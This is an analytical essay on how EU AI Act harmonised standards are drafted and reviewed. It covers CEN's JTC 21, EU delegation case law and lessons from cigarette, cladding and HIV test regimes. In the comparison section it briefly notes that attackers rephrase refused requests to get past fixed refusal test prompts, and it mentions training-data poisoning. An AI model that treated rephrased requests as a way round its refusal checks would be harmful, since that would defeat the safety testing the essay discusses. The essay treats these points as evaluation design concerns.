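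The formal routes into the two committees also differ. The UK's AI Security Institute could seek a place on JTC 21 through BSI, the British standards body, which is still a member of CEN. The US has no national body in CEN, so a US government evaluator would have to work through SC 42.

At least one AI safety organisation, the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, takes part in both committees. It attended JTC 21's plenary in November 2025 through national delegations. James Gealy, SaferAI's head of standardisation, supports both committees, particularly on the risk management standard for the AI Act, according to his OECD profile page. He previously spent fifteen years in the space industry, where he trained satellite operators and tested spacecraft that resupply the International Space Station. That work is valuable experience of managing rare and serious failures, but judging whether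 a model can help someone make a pathogen takes a different skill.

Outsiders can't easily check what SaferAI or any other group has changed, because experts are not allowed to reveal the content of unfinished drafts or the details of discussions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), which Gealy co-wrote, uses the January 2026 working drafts as sources but describes most of them only by their publicly known scope. A safety organisation that secured an important clause therefore could not point to the wording until the public enquiry, and even then readers could not see who had proposed it.

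The same paper quotes a report by The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, which concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents", meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. OWASP, a community of software security specialists with a liaison to JTC 21, has published a list of the main threats to such systems. Nannini and colleagues report that this work came too late for the drafting of the cybersecurity standard and that the working documents did not yet reflect it.

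People also disagree about whether loss of control is a real problem. In a footnote, Nannini and colleagues place systems that change their own goals without outside control in "the domain of science fiction". One footnote in a long paper is weak evidence of what each author believes, but the claim conflicts with EU policy. The AI Act imposes extra duties on the most capable models to address systemic risks, which include loss of control, according to ETUC's September newsletter.

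JTC 21 had little reason to recruit specialists in catastrophic risk. The Commission asked it for standards on high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and called for expertise in fundamental rights. Civil society groups with that expertise joined, including 5Rights, which works on children's rights online, and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. A specialist would also have had difficulty starting separate work on dangerous capabilities. In September 2025, the Technical Board of CEN and CENELEC postponed all new AI projects not directly linked to the Commission's request until the requested standards had been through public enquiry.

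### Hazardous knowledge in an open process

Even if the right experts joined, they could not tell the committee everything they know. A good biological test concentrates on the steps where most amateurs fail, so explaining in detail why the test includes those steps would also help someone trying to get past them. Published questions from any kind of test can also end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then show only that the model has seen the answers.

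JTC 21's confidentiality rules do not solve this. They make public scrutiny difficult by keeping working documents from the general public, but they are much too loose for a discussion of how to build a weapon. The Commission advises anyone who wants to see the documents to register with a national body and ask to take part. Around 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the November 2025 plenary, which observers from Japan and Canada also attended. Huawei and its US competitors both have staff on the committee. Governments normally share classified information only with people who have a security clearance and a need to know it, and JTC 21 does not select its members on that basis.

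Any secrecy within the committee would also end once the draft went to public enquiry. CEN's members sell the finished standard. Once the Commission has cited it, a 2024 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice gives the public a right of access to it.

A standard could instead work like a driving theory test, which has a public syllabus but secret questions. It would specify the hazards to cover, the testers' qualifications, the effort they must put into elicitation and the form of the report. A government institute or an approved laboratory would keep the test tasks secret and replace any that leaked or became too easy.

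This would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's checklist for assessing harmonised standards. Under the checklist, tests should be reproducible by others and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way, and requirements should apply to the product itself rather than to a company's competence or resources. A test with secret tasks that only a few qualified people can run fits neither requirement well. The Commission may not apply the second rigidly, since it has itself requested a standard on quality management, which mostly concerns how a provider organises its work. Reproducibility is the harder problem, because a provider that failed a secret test would want to see the evidence, and the laboratory might have to refuse.

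The laboratory would also gain considerable power. If the published standard required only that a model undergo a suitable biological test, whoever chose the secret tasks would decide how hard the test was. JTC 21 would have written the standard, but national bodies and the public would be unable to comment on its most important part.

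## What courts and the Ombudsman require of delegated standards

Deciding how hard a safety test should be involves discretion, and EU law limits how much discretion the institutions may delegate to outside bodies. The limit comes from a dispute in the 1950s, when the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, left two private bodies in Brussels to run a levy on steel firms to subsidise imported scrap. One of them estimated what an Italian firm called Meroni owed, and the High Authority ordered Meroni to pay without properly explaining the figure.

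The Court of Justice annulled the order in *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). It accepted that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if a court can check their use against objective criteria. It may not delegate wide discretion that amounts to making policy, because the treaties give that responsibility to particular institutions. The delegate must also observe the duties that would have bound the institution, such as the duty to give reasons.

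In 2014 the Court relaxed this rule for EU agencies. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) can restrict short selling (betting that a share price will fall) when financial markets are under threat. The United Kingdom argued that this power gave the agency too much discretion. The Court upheld it because the legislation set conditions for its use and courts could review the result. The Court also noted that ESMA was a public body created by the EU legislature, unlike the private bodies in *Meroni*. CEN and CENELEC are private associations under Belgian law, so the ruling is of limited help to them.

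The usual defence of harmonised standards, that the EU delegates nothing, works well enough for a lift brake but less well for AI. The defence relies on firms being free to ignore a standard, and on the standard having no legal effect until the Commission cites it. The law makes the goal of a lift brake fairly clear, but the AI Act leaves a committee more to decide. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of September 2025, the European Ombudsman wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "not only technical but also broader discretionary choices" about the right level of protection for safety and fundamental rights. That is close to the kind of power that an institution must keep under *Meroni*.

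### James Elliott Construction (2016)

The Irish firm James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin on a layer of crushed rock supplied by Irish Asphalt. Cracks appeared in the floors and ceilings because the rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell when exposed to air and moisture. The firm repaired the damage for about €1.5 million and sued Irish Asphalt.

Irish law required the rock to be of merchantable quality. A harmonised standard, EN 13242, also covered such rock and had its own test methods. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it had jurisdiction to interpret a harmonised standard. It also asked whether the standard controlled how the builder could prove its case, and whether a presumption that the rock was fit for use applied to the contract.

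The Court held that it could interpret the standard because a cited harmonised standard is part of EU law. A private organisation wrote EN 13242, but it did so to implement a directive, at the Commission's request and under its supervision, and the standard's legal effects depended on the Commission publishing its reference. On the contract, the Court sided with the builder. The directive was meant to help construction products cross borders, and it did not govern how an Irish court decides whether a buyer received rock of adequate quality.

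A year later the Court used its new jurisdiction in a case about Anstar, a Finnish manufacturer, and ruled on which metal fixings a standard for structural steel covered. National courts could use the same procedure to ask what a clause in an AI standard means, such as one that calls for "representative" test data.

The *James Elliott* judgment did not settle whether the Court could also strike down a standard, and it did not apply the *Meroni* test. But it made the European Commission more careful. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission listed the changes it had made since the ruling, including a new template for standardisation requests and guidance for officials on checking standards before citation. It also moved citations from the notices part of the Official Journal to the legislation part.

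### Public.Resource.Org (2024)

In 2018, the US non-profit Public.Resource.Org, which puts legal texts online, and the Irish non-profit Right to Know asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards. Three were about toy safety, and the fourth was about testing coated objects for the release of nickel, a common cause of skin allergies. The Commission refused, saying that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of the standards bodies, whose members sell these documents. The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, upheld the refusal in 2021.

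The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in March 2024 and annulled the refusal. It reasoned that cited standards are part of EU law, so people must be able to read them free of charge, and that this public interest outweighs the commercial interest. Someone may need the text of a standard to find out whether a product complies with the law.

The European Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, and it holds that a standard does so once it is cited. The ruling should therefore have covered EN 18286 from October 2026. The law firm Arthur Cox tells its clients in *Horizon Scanner* (2026) that following EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17. If Article 40 does not extend the presumption that far, someone could argue that the standard lacks the legal effect on which the Court relied, though the Commission would find it awkward to argue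 this about a standard it has cited.

A person who obtains a standard from the Commission may read it, but the Court left open whether copyright allows her to republish it. ISO and IEC took the Commission to the General Court in late 2024 over the release of harmonised standards that reproduce their international texts. Their case is about access and copyright, so it doesn't test whether the content of a standard is good enough. The Commission's proposal of October 2026 for a new standardisation regulation would make certain standards referenced in EU law freely accessible, according to Legal 500's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026).

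### Can a court annul a weak standard?

The EU courts probably cannot annul a CEN standard directly. Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, they can annul the acts of EU institutions, bodies, offices and agencies, and CEN is none of these. An applicant would instead have to challenge the Commission's decision to cite the standard. In *Global Garden Products* (2017), a case about lawnmowers, the General Court accepted that such a decision can be challenged. If the applicant won, firms could still buy and use the standard, but they would lose the presumption of conformity.

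A challenger faces three obstacles to winning. The challenger must file within about two months of publication, but problems with an AI test may take years to appear. A private applicant must also show that the decision directly concerns her, which is much easier for a manufacturer than for a member of the public. Finally, EU judges are reluctant to second-guess complex technical assessments and usually intervene only if the Commission made a manifest error, overlooked relevant evidence or gave inadequate reasons.

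In a similar case, Germany formally objected that harmonised standards for wood flooring and sports surfaces contained no adequate way to assess emissions of dangerous substances. The Commission kept its references to the standards in the Official Journal, and Germany sued. It lost in the General Court in 2019 and on appeal in 2020. Few private applicants could match the technical evidence available to the German government.

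### Who answers for the content?

Critics use the two rulings and *Meroni* to argue that the Commission is responsible for the substance of every standard it cites, including the tests and the required results. They reason that if a cited standard is part of EU law, a public institution must be responsible for its content. CEN and CENELEC are private, and *Meroni* prevents the Commission from giving them unrestricted discretion over policy.

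In January 2025 the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. The European Ombudsman found this hard to reconcile with the case law, because *James Elliott* refers to the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work.

The European Commission replied that this quotation was incomplete, because it had also said that it could review finished standards and decide whether to endorse them. It now acknowledged having a "central role" before, during and after drafting, but described standardisation as a private, market-driven activity. It said its job was to check standards against the law, not to interfere in their technical substance.

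This line is hard to maintain for AI. A standard might let a provider of hiring software test for bias on any sample of applicants it likes. The choice of sample is technical, but a bad sample can hide discrimination that the law is supposed to prevent. The Commission says it will check whether each standard offers a guaranteed level of protection, and it can't do that here without judging the sample. Its position makes more sense as a rule about drafting, under which the Commission may reject a clause but may not write a replacement. Even so, because the Commission can reject a standard, it should be answerable for the ones it accepts.

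The Commission has a reason to resist a wider duty. If it had to redo the experts' work on every standard, it would need many more experts of its own, and citation would take longer.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint about the AI standards to the Ombudsman in 2025, as case 1974/2025/MIK. It wanted the Commission to do four things:

1. publish the affiliations of the experts who write the standards;
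2. make consultants declare their interests and name the clients they represent;
3. publish the minutes and working documents of the committees;
4. improve the balance of interests among the experts.

Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 and sent the Commission 13 questions about its role, the openness of the process and the range of participants. She also asked to inspect documents, including the results of the Commission's interim reviews and a list of JTC 21's members with their employers.

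The European Commission replied that its digital policy department does not receive minutes directly. It added in a footnote that five AI Office officials and a few of their colleagues can log in to JTC 21's folders on the standards bodies' platform. The EU's access law covers documents that an institution holds, and the Commission appears to treat documents it can read on someone else's platform as ones it does not hold. That argument is weaker for the draft standards, because the Commission reviewed all of them in February 2025 and the standards bodies must send it any draft it asks for.

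The Commission also argued that the *Public.Resource.Org* ruling does not cover drafts, minutes and experts' contributions, even those in its possession, because they have no legal effect. It added that it had to refuse access because releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially.

The Commission pointed out that the platform does not list the experts' employers. Under the standards bodies' code of conduct, participants also must not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. A journalist or researcher therefore has no official source for checking whether a particular company wrote a particular test.

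The Commission did not apply its conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups to JTC 21, partly because doing so would mean losing industry experts, and partly because expert groups help it prepare policy, whereas standards bodies are private and organise themselves. These are reasonable objections to banning people with a commercial interest, but poor objections to making consultants name their clients, since disclosure would not exclude anybody.

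In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, an April 2026 letter responding to the Commission's reply, the European Ombudsman did not accept that the case law had settled the matter. The Court had ruled on finished and approved standards but had taken no position on whether the public interest might also require releasing agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to find out what legal means the Commission has to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

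The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, announced the outcome of her inquiry on 27 November 2026. She asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent, even though CEN and CENELEC hold most of the documents. The Commission can decline, because her findings do not bind EU institutions. Her strongest means of pressure is publicity, including a special report to the European Parliament. Her inquiry concerned how the standards are made, so she did not judge whether any test in them is strict enough.

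### What an injured person could challenge

Suppose a 58-year-old woman is turned down for a job because hiring software ranks older applicants too low. The software's provider followed a cited standard, but the standard allowed a test sample with hardly anyone over 50.

Her best claim is probably against the employer, in a national court. EU law prohibits age discrimination in employment, and once she presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate. The provider's compliance with a standard is not a defence in itself. *James Elliott* supports her by analogy, because the presumption in that case also arose under product law and did not decide a separate claim under national law.

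She can also complain to the market surveillance authority, which can demand the provider's test records. The presumption of conformity is a bigger obstacle here because it puts the burden of proof on the authority. The authority also does not have to act on her complaint.

Physical injuries are treated differently. If an AI fall detector fails to call for help and its owner is badly hurt, he can sue the manufacturer for a defective product without proving negligence. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software. A manufacturer can escape liability if mandatory legal requirements caused the defect, but harmonised standards are voluntary, so following a weak one should not be a defence.

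He may also have a claim against a notified body that approved the device. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), a case about breast implants made with industrial silicone, the Court of Justice held that the notified body had no general duty to test the implants or make surprise inspections, but had to act if it had evidence that the implants might not comply. National law determined whether it then owed compensation to patients.

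None of these claims directly challenges the standard. A national judge can ask the Court of Justice whether the Commission was right to cite it, and only that Court can declare the citation invalid. But the judge needs a reason to ask, and if the standard is no defence to the discrimination claim, the woman can win without a court deciding whether the standard was good enough. The question is more likely to come up when an authority orders a provider to withdraw its software and the provider relies on the standard in court, and she may not be a party to that case.

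She could in theory sue the EU for damages in the General Court, arguing that the Commission should never have cited the standard. She would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect people like her, and that the breach caused her loss. Causation would be very hard to prove because the employer, the provider and the committee all made choices of their own.

Lawsuits by injured people are even less useful against catastrophic risk. If a future standard for general-purpose models contained a weak test for help with biological weapons, nobody could show a personal injury until a model that passed the test had helped someone carry out an attack. Member states, the Parliament and the Council can challenge a citation without showing that it affects them, but they face the same two-month limit. A government that noticed the weakness later would have to object formally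 to the Commission and then, like Germany, sue if the Commission kept the standard in place.

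## Safety tests set for cigarettes, cladding and HIV test kits

In 2018 the Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd, a foundation that campaigns against smoking among young people, asked the Dutch product safety authority, the NVWA, to take filter cigarettes off the market. It argued that they exceeded EU limits and passed the official test only because the test was flawed. The NVWA and the health ministry came to agree, but the foundation finally lost its case in October 2026 because EU law had prescribed the test and the Dutch authorities could not choose another.

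### Cigarettes and the smoking machine

A 2014 EU directive limits the smoke from one cigarette to 10 mg of tar, 1 mg of nicotine and 10 mg of carbon monoxide. The legislature chose these figures but left the measurement methods to ISO. The directive names one ISO standard for each substance and another for checking accuracy, and all four refer to ISO 3308, which covers the smoking machine. The machine takes a two-second puff of 35 millilitres once a minute.

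Many filters have a ring of tiny holes that let in clean air when the machine puffs, which dilutes the smoke before the laboratory measures it. A smoker's lips and fingers cover many of the holes, so the smoker gets less air and more smoke. In a stricter method called Canadian Intense, the laboratory seals all the holes and the machine takes a 55-millilitre puff every 30 seconds.

RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, used the stricter method in 2018 on cigarettes sold in the Netherlands. The campaigners argued that, for ventilated brands, readings with the filter covered were 2 to more than 20 times higher than ISO readings, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd and Others v Staatssecretaris van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (2022). TabakNee, the foundation's own website, gives an average of two to three times in *So the tobacco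 industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026). The highest ratios probably come from brands with so many holes that the machine draws in mostly air. RIVM later repeated the study and again found every filter cigarette on the Dutch market well over the limits, as the state secretary for health reported in the Tweede Kamer's *Tabaksbeleid* (2023).

The holes explain only part of the difference. Canadian Intense draws 110 millilitres a minute through the cigarette, against 35 under the ISO method, so it would give higher readings even for a filter without holes. If the EU kept its limits and switched to the stricter method, it would ban practically every filter cigarette. That would be a policy decision as well as a scientific correction, because a limit in milligrams means little without a specified test method. But the foundation replied, with good reason, that the directive defines emissions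 as what a product releases when "consumed as intended", and that smokers cover holes in the filter with their lips.

Cigarette companies helped to set the ISO method. Nobody disputed this in the Dutch case, and the state secretary said the tobacco industry had developed the method. In *Whose standard is it, anyway?* (2001), Stella Bialous and Derek Yach traced how companies did much of the technical work for ISO's tobacco committee through CORESTA, an industry research association. The companies may not have rigged the method from the start, since the 35-millilitre puff goes back to a US test of the 1960s, before ventilated filters became common. Manufacturers then changed the cigarette, and the committee kept the old settings. ISO published a separate standard for more intense machine smoking in 2018, but the directive still names the earlier standards.

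### Eight years in court

The NVWA refused the foundation's request because the cigarettes passed the ISO test, which it considered the only test the directive allowed (Rechtbank Rotterdam, 2022). The Rotterdam court asked the Court of Justice whether the directive could validly prescribe the ISO methods.

In February 2022, in case C-160/20, the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive and confirmed that its limits apply only to ISO measurements. The Court held that the industry's part in writing the standards did not make the provision invalid, because the World Health Organization's tobacco convention requires governments to protect health policy from the industry's interests but does not ban all industry participation. The Court also declined to consider the RIVM study, which came four years after the directive was adopted. EU judges assess a law on the information the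 legislature had when it adopted it, so later evidence that a test is misleading does not invalidate the law that prescribes it.

The campaigners did win one point. The Official Journal had never published the ISO standards, so the Court held that they bound companies with access to them but not the general public. If the standards did not bind the foundation, the Dutch court would have to look for a method that reflected how people actually smoke and protected health.

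The Rotterdam court ruled in November 2022 that the ISO method did not fit the directive, and it told the NVWA to enforce the limits. The NVWA appealed, although it wanted to act against these cigarettes. According to a briefing for the state secretary, published by the Dutch government's publications service, Officiële bekendmakingen, the authorities wanted a firmer legal basis before they confronted the industry. The government's lawyers advised that the Netherlands could not prescribe its own method, because only the European Commission can change the method.

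The appeal tribunal sent new questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In April 2026 the Court held that people must have free access to the standards and that the EU must bear the cost, according to its *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026). But everyone in the case had already seen the standards, so the foundation could not insist on a different method. The tribunal then annulled the Rotterdam judgment, and Blik op Nieuws' *NVWA hoeft toch niet handhavend op te treden tegen verkoop filtersigaretten* reports that this decision is final. TabakNee suggests that a claimant who had never seen the standards might do better. Even if that is right, such a claim will no longer work once the EU provides the free access that the Court requires.

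The directive allows the Commission to adapt the methods to new science, but neither the foundation nor the Dutch government could make it do so.

### Cladding and the BS 8414 fire test

On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, killed 72 people. It spread up the outside of the building through panels with a polyethylene core, backed by plastic foam insulation. England's building regulations required external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire". Government guidance called Approved Document B explained how to achieve this, and builders who followed it could cite this as evidence of compliance.

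For tall buildings, the guidance gave builders two main options. They could choose materials with suitable fire ratings, or have a laboratory test a complete wall system under BS 8414, a British Standard. The laboratory builds a section of wall more than eight metres high, with a second section at a right angle to it. Staff light a stack of timber in an opening at the bottom to imitate a fire bursting out of a window. Sensors record the temperature 2.5 and 5 metres above the opening.

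BS 8414 describes only how to run the test. The pass mark is in BR 135, a report by BRE, a research establishment that the government privatised in 1997. A wall fails if, within 15 minutes of the fire reaching the lower sensors, the upper ones reach 600°C above the starting temperature for at least 30 seconds. BRE also developed the test method and ran a laboratory that sold the test to manufacturers.

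A pass applies only to the wall that the laboratory built. Foam that passes the test behind a cement board may burn fiercely behind a plastic-cored panel, and gaps, fixings and fire barriers also affect the result. But manufacturers usually sell one component, and a certificate for one wall does little to help them sell insulation for towers with different walls.

The public inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire published its final report in September 2024. Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for ‘systematic dishonesty’ by inquiry report* reports that the inquiry called the "systematic dishonesty" of manufacturers "one very significant reason" why the tower had combustible cladding. In 2005, a wall containing Kingspan's K15 insulation passed a large-scale test. The inquiry found that Kingspan knew the result covered only that wall but marketed K15 for high-rise buildings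 in general, according to Inside Housing's *Systematic dishonesty by product manufacturers very significant reason for Grenfell's deadly cladding*. The Independent reports that Kingspan has long said that K15 made up 5% of the tower's insulation and that builders used it without the company's knowledge.

Celotex wanted to compete in the market Kingspan had created. The inquiry found that Celotex "embarked on a dishonest scheme to mislead its customers", as quoted by the law firm Beale & Co. The wall Celotex tested in May 2014 contained fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards in critical places, but the company did not mention them when it described the wall to customers. The inquiry found that BRE was complicit. Celotex launched the insulation, RS5000, that August, and it became the main insulation on Grenfell Tower.

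Arconic, which made the panels, had test results showing that they burned much worse when bent into hollow cassettes, as they were at Grenfell, than when riveted flat. The inquiry found that Arconic concealed the extent of this danger from 2005 until after the fire.

Private certification should have exposed some of this. The British Board of Agrément issued certificates for Arconic's panels and for K15, and a company representing local authority building inspectors issued them for K15 and RS5000. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* describes such certificates as "a powerful marketing tool". The certifiers depended on fees from the manufacturers they assessed, and the inquiry criticised them for putting too much weight on keeping those customers. It also found that the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which is supposed to check the certifiers, supervised them too weakly.

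The wall at Grenfell would not necessarily have passed BS 8414. Nobody tested it before the fire. When the government later had a similar combination of panel and foam tested, the laboratory had to stop the test in less than nine minutes. The industry had instead justified such panels with a rating called Class 0, which was based on small-scale tests. The inquiry found that officials had known since a large test in 2001 how violently the panels could burn, but had left Class 0 in the guidance.

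BS 8414's 15-minute pass mark does not show whether residents can safely stay in their flats while firefighters deal with a fire, which was the plan at Grenfell. The inquiry recommended new test methods that would give fire engineers the information they need to judge this. Ministers had already decided in 2018 to ban combustible materials in the external walls of most new residential buildings over 18 metres, instead of relying on the test.

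### HIV test kits

The EU itself set the figures for HIV tests. Its 2017 regulation on diagnostic devices puts these tests in the highest of four risk classes, partly because a missed infection in a blood donor can spread to patients who receive the blood. The regulation lets the Commission adopt common specifications, the type of document that Article 41 of the AI Act provides for as a fallback. The Commission did so for HIV and several other infections in Implementing Regulation 2022/1107, which built on specifications the EU first adopted in 2002.

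The main measures are sensitivity, the share of infected samples that a kit detects, and specificity, the share of uninfected samples that it correctly clears. For ordinary first-line laboratory tests that look for antibodies, the Commission requires the following:

| Samples | Minimum number | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Positive for HIV-1, including less common subtypes | 400 | The kit detects every true positive |
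| Positive for HIV-2 | 100 | The kit detects every true positive |
| Unselected blood donors | 5,000 | Specificity of at least 99.5% |
| Hospital patients | 200 | The manufacturer identifies any limitations |
| Blood likely to cause false positives | 100 | The manufacturer identifies any limitations |

Rapid tests need a specificity of at least 99%, on at least 1,000 blood donations.

The sample sizes determine how much a good result can prove. If a kit detects all 500 positive samples, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (at 95% confidence, assuming the samples are random). With only 50 samples, a perfect score would be compatible with a miss rate of almost 6%. The specificity rule is more lenient, allowing up to 25 false alarms among 5,000 donors, because a second test can correct a false alarm, but an infected person whom the first test cleared may never be retested.

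The Commission could set these numbers because specialists agree on what a correct result is. Laboratories can confirm an HIV infection with other methods, and they store blood from people with confirmed infections. The stored blood includes series of samples from newly infected people, which show how soon after infection a kit can detect HIV. The World Health Organization supplies reference materials, so laboratories in different countries can test their kits against the same substance.

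The tests could still fail. In 1994 researchers reported in *The Lancet* that some kits missed infections with a rare variant of the virus, HIV-1 group O. A kit can score perfectly on a collection of samples that lacks the variant it cannot detect, so the choice of samples matters as much as their number. For very early infections, the Commission requires kits to match the state of the art rather than meet a fixed figure, so the requirement rises as competing kits improve.

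The manufacturer runs the performance study, but a notified body must assess it, and an EU reference laboratory also tests the kit. Self-tests must meet the same standards of accuracy and be tried out by ordinary users. As under the AI Act, a manufacturer may depart from common specifications if it can justify an equivalent solution.

Long experience with the disease helped but was not essential. The same 2022 regulation covers tests for the virus that causes Covid-19, which was unknown before the end of 2019. Within three years, laboratories had plenty of samples and a reliable way to confirm infections, and the Commission could adapt requirements it already used for other viruses.

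### Who decided each part

| | Cigarettes | Cladding, before the 2018 ban | HIV test kits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must test | EU legislature: approved laboratories, independent of the industry, verify the readings | Government guidance: a laboratory, in practice one that the manufacturer paid | EU legislature: the manufacturer, with checks by a notified body and a reference laboratory |
| Hazards covered | EU legislature: tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide | UK government: fire spreading over external walls | European Commission: missed infections and false alarms |
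| Method | ISO committee, with industry participation | British Standards committee, from a BRE method | European Commission |
| Acceptable result | EU legislature: 10, 1 and 10 mg | BRE, in a report that the guidance adopted | European Commission |

The EU legislature kept control of the cigarette limits and required independent laboratories, so delegation alone does not explain the failures. The laboratories had to use a method that undermined the limits. A government could make the same mistake with AI if it strictly limited how much help a model may give with a cyberattack but let a committee choose the test prompts. Someone planning an attack will rephrase a refused request and try again, much as a smoker covers the holes in the filter. A model that refuses the committee's fixed prompts may therefore give attackers much more help than the test measured.

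The AI Act gives authorities more discretion than the tobacco directive gave the NVWA, because it lets them rebut the presumption of conformity. If a standard for hiring software used an unrealistic test, an authority could rely on a better study to show that the software breaks the law, without waiting for the Commission to change the test. Authorities would lose this power if a later law made one AI test compulsory and exclusive.

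The cladding case applies to AI products built from several parts. A developer may test a language model with its own filters, and another company may then connect the model to a web browser and replace the filters. The original result no longer covers the product customers use, just as Kingspan's result did not cover every wall containing K15. A useful certificate would name the model version, the filters and the tools, and would lapse when one of them changed in a way that could affect the result. That condition is harder to apply to software than to a wall, because developers can update a product every week without anyone outside noticing.

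Given Celotex's hidden boards, a simpler precaution would be to have someone check that the tested system is the one on sale. Arconic had unfavourable results for years before the fire, so developers could also be required to disclose every test they ran. Paying for the tests is harder. The Grenfell inquiry wanted a single construction regulator to take over certification from private bodies, but the UK government replied in 2025 that this would create a new conflict of interest within the regulator. For AI, a public levy on developers could fund independent evaluators without letting each developer choose its own.

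The HIV rules are a good model for AI that does one job with checkable answers. A public authority could require skin cancer detection software to find a stated share of the tumours in a large set of images, because biopsies can confirm which patients had cancer. The images would have to include patients with different skin colours, for the same reason that HIV kits must be tested on blood containing different subtypes of the virus.

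General-purpose models are much further from this position, since evaluators have no set of confirmed cases of a model enabling a biological attack. Common specifications for these models could not just replace the blood samples in the HIV table with questions about viruses, because a model might answer all 500 questions wrongly and still help a skilled attacker with the one step the questions left out.

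## Testing duties for high-risk AI systems

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to test them. Unlike the EU's rules for HIV test kits, it doesn't specify how many samples must be tested or how many errors are allowed. JTC 21's draft standards are supposed to supply the technical detail, but so far they mostly let the provider choose the figures.

### What Articles 9 and 15 require

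Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs for the whole life of the product. The provider must identify, estimate and address foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must also test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. A metric is a way of scoring the system, such as the share of tumours it detects. A probabilistic threshold is the score it has to reach, expressed as a rate because even a good AI system makes some mistakes. The provider has to set both before the test so that it cannot choose them to suit the results.

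Article 9 requires the risk that remains after the provider's measures (the residual risk) to be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. It does not specify who makes this judgment.

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout the system's life. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Commission's standardisation request defines accuracy as a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, and distinguishes this from statistical accuracy. A robust system keeps working when its inputs contain errors or conditions change. Cybersecurity includes protection against attacks specific to AI, such as inserting false examples into the training data.

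Articles 10 and 12 also affect testing. Article 10 requires providers to use sufficiently representative data, including test data, and to check it for bias. Article 12 requires the system to keep automatic logs, which let people check whether it performs as well in use as it did in testing.

### The drafts at the end of 2026

JTC 21 told member state officials in September 2025 which standards it was developing, in a presentation published as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). Apart from EN 18286, on quality management, the main ones are:

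| Draft | Article it supports | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | 9 | Sent for public enquiry on 7 May 2026; German comment period ended on 11 November |
| Trustworthiness framework, Part 1: logging (prEN 18229-1) | 12 | Sent for public enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| Trustworthiness framework, Part 2: transparency (prEN 18229-2) | 13 | Committee stage ended on 5 May 2026; German draft due in January 2027 |
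| Trustworthiness framework, Part 4: accuracy (prEN 18229-4) | 15 | Project began on 4 August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | 15 | Public enquiry from 15 May to 14 July 2026 |
| Bias (prEN 18283) | 10 | In development in September 2025 |
| Datasets | 10 | In development in September 2025 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | In development in September 2025 |

The trustworthiness framework has had the most trouble. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, an appeal for more experts to join the work, shows that JTC 21 meant the framework to cover five of the Commission's ten items: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The committee has since divided the framework differently. The risk management draft of May 2026 still refers to a Part 1 on logging, transparency and human oversight, but the Part 1 that CEN sent out three weeks later covers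 only logging.

Part 2 used to be about accuracy and robustness, but CEN-CENELEC now list it as transparency. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), a Serbian catalogue entry, still has the old title, and DIN has the old title above a description of the new contents. Accuracy has moved to Part 4, and robustness appears in neither part's new title. DIN dates the start of the accuracy project to 4 August 2026, two days after the accuracy requirement would have taken effect under the Act's original timetable.

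### What the public drafts settle

The risk management draft answers the question that Article 9 leaves open by having the provider decide whether a risk is acceptable. According to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue page with the draft's opening pages, providers must "establish objective criteria for risk acceptability", but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It has clauses on how to set these criteria for each residual risk and for the overall risk. Its testing clause covers the test plan, tests in real-world conditions, monitoring and reporting. Annexes give examples of hazards and discuss what evidence can support the criteria, but they are informative, so providers do not have to follow them.

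This is an established approach. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, also requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the acceptable levels itself. But a pacemaker manufacturer also has detailed pacemaker standards to follow, and a notified body reviews its evidence. A company that sells hiring software has much more freedom under the same process, because it assesses its own system and has no product standard for hiring.

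The logging draft is more specific. In the sample text of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the provider first decides how closely someone must be able to reconstruct what the system did. It then answers set questions about each hazardous situation, and some answers trigger extra requirements. For example, if the harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until people can identify the harm and trace its cause. For systems that recognise faces in a crowd, the draft has separate clauses on recording the period of use, the reference database, the input data and the people who reviewed the result, all of which the Act already lists. In other cases, the provider works out which events to log.

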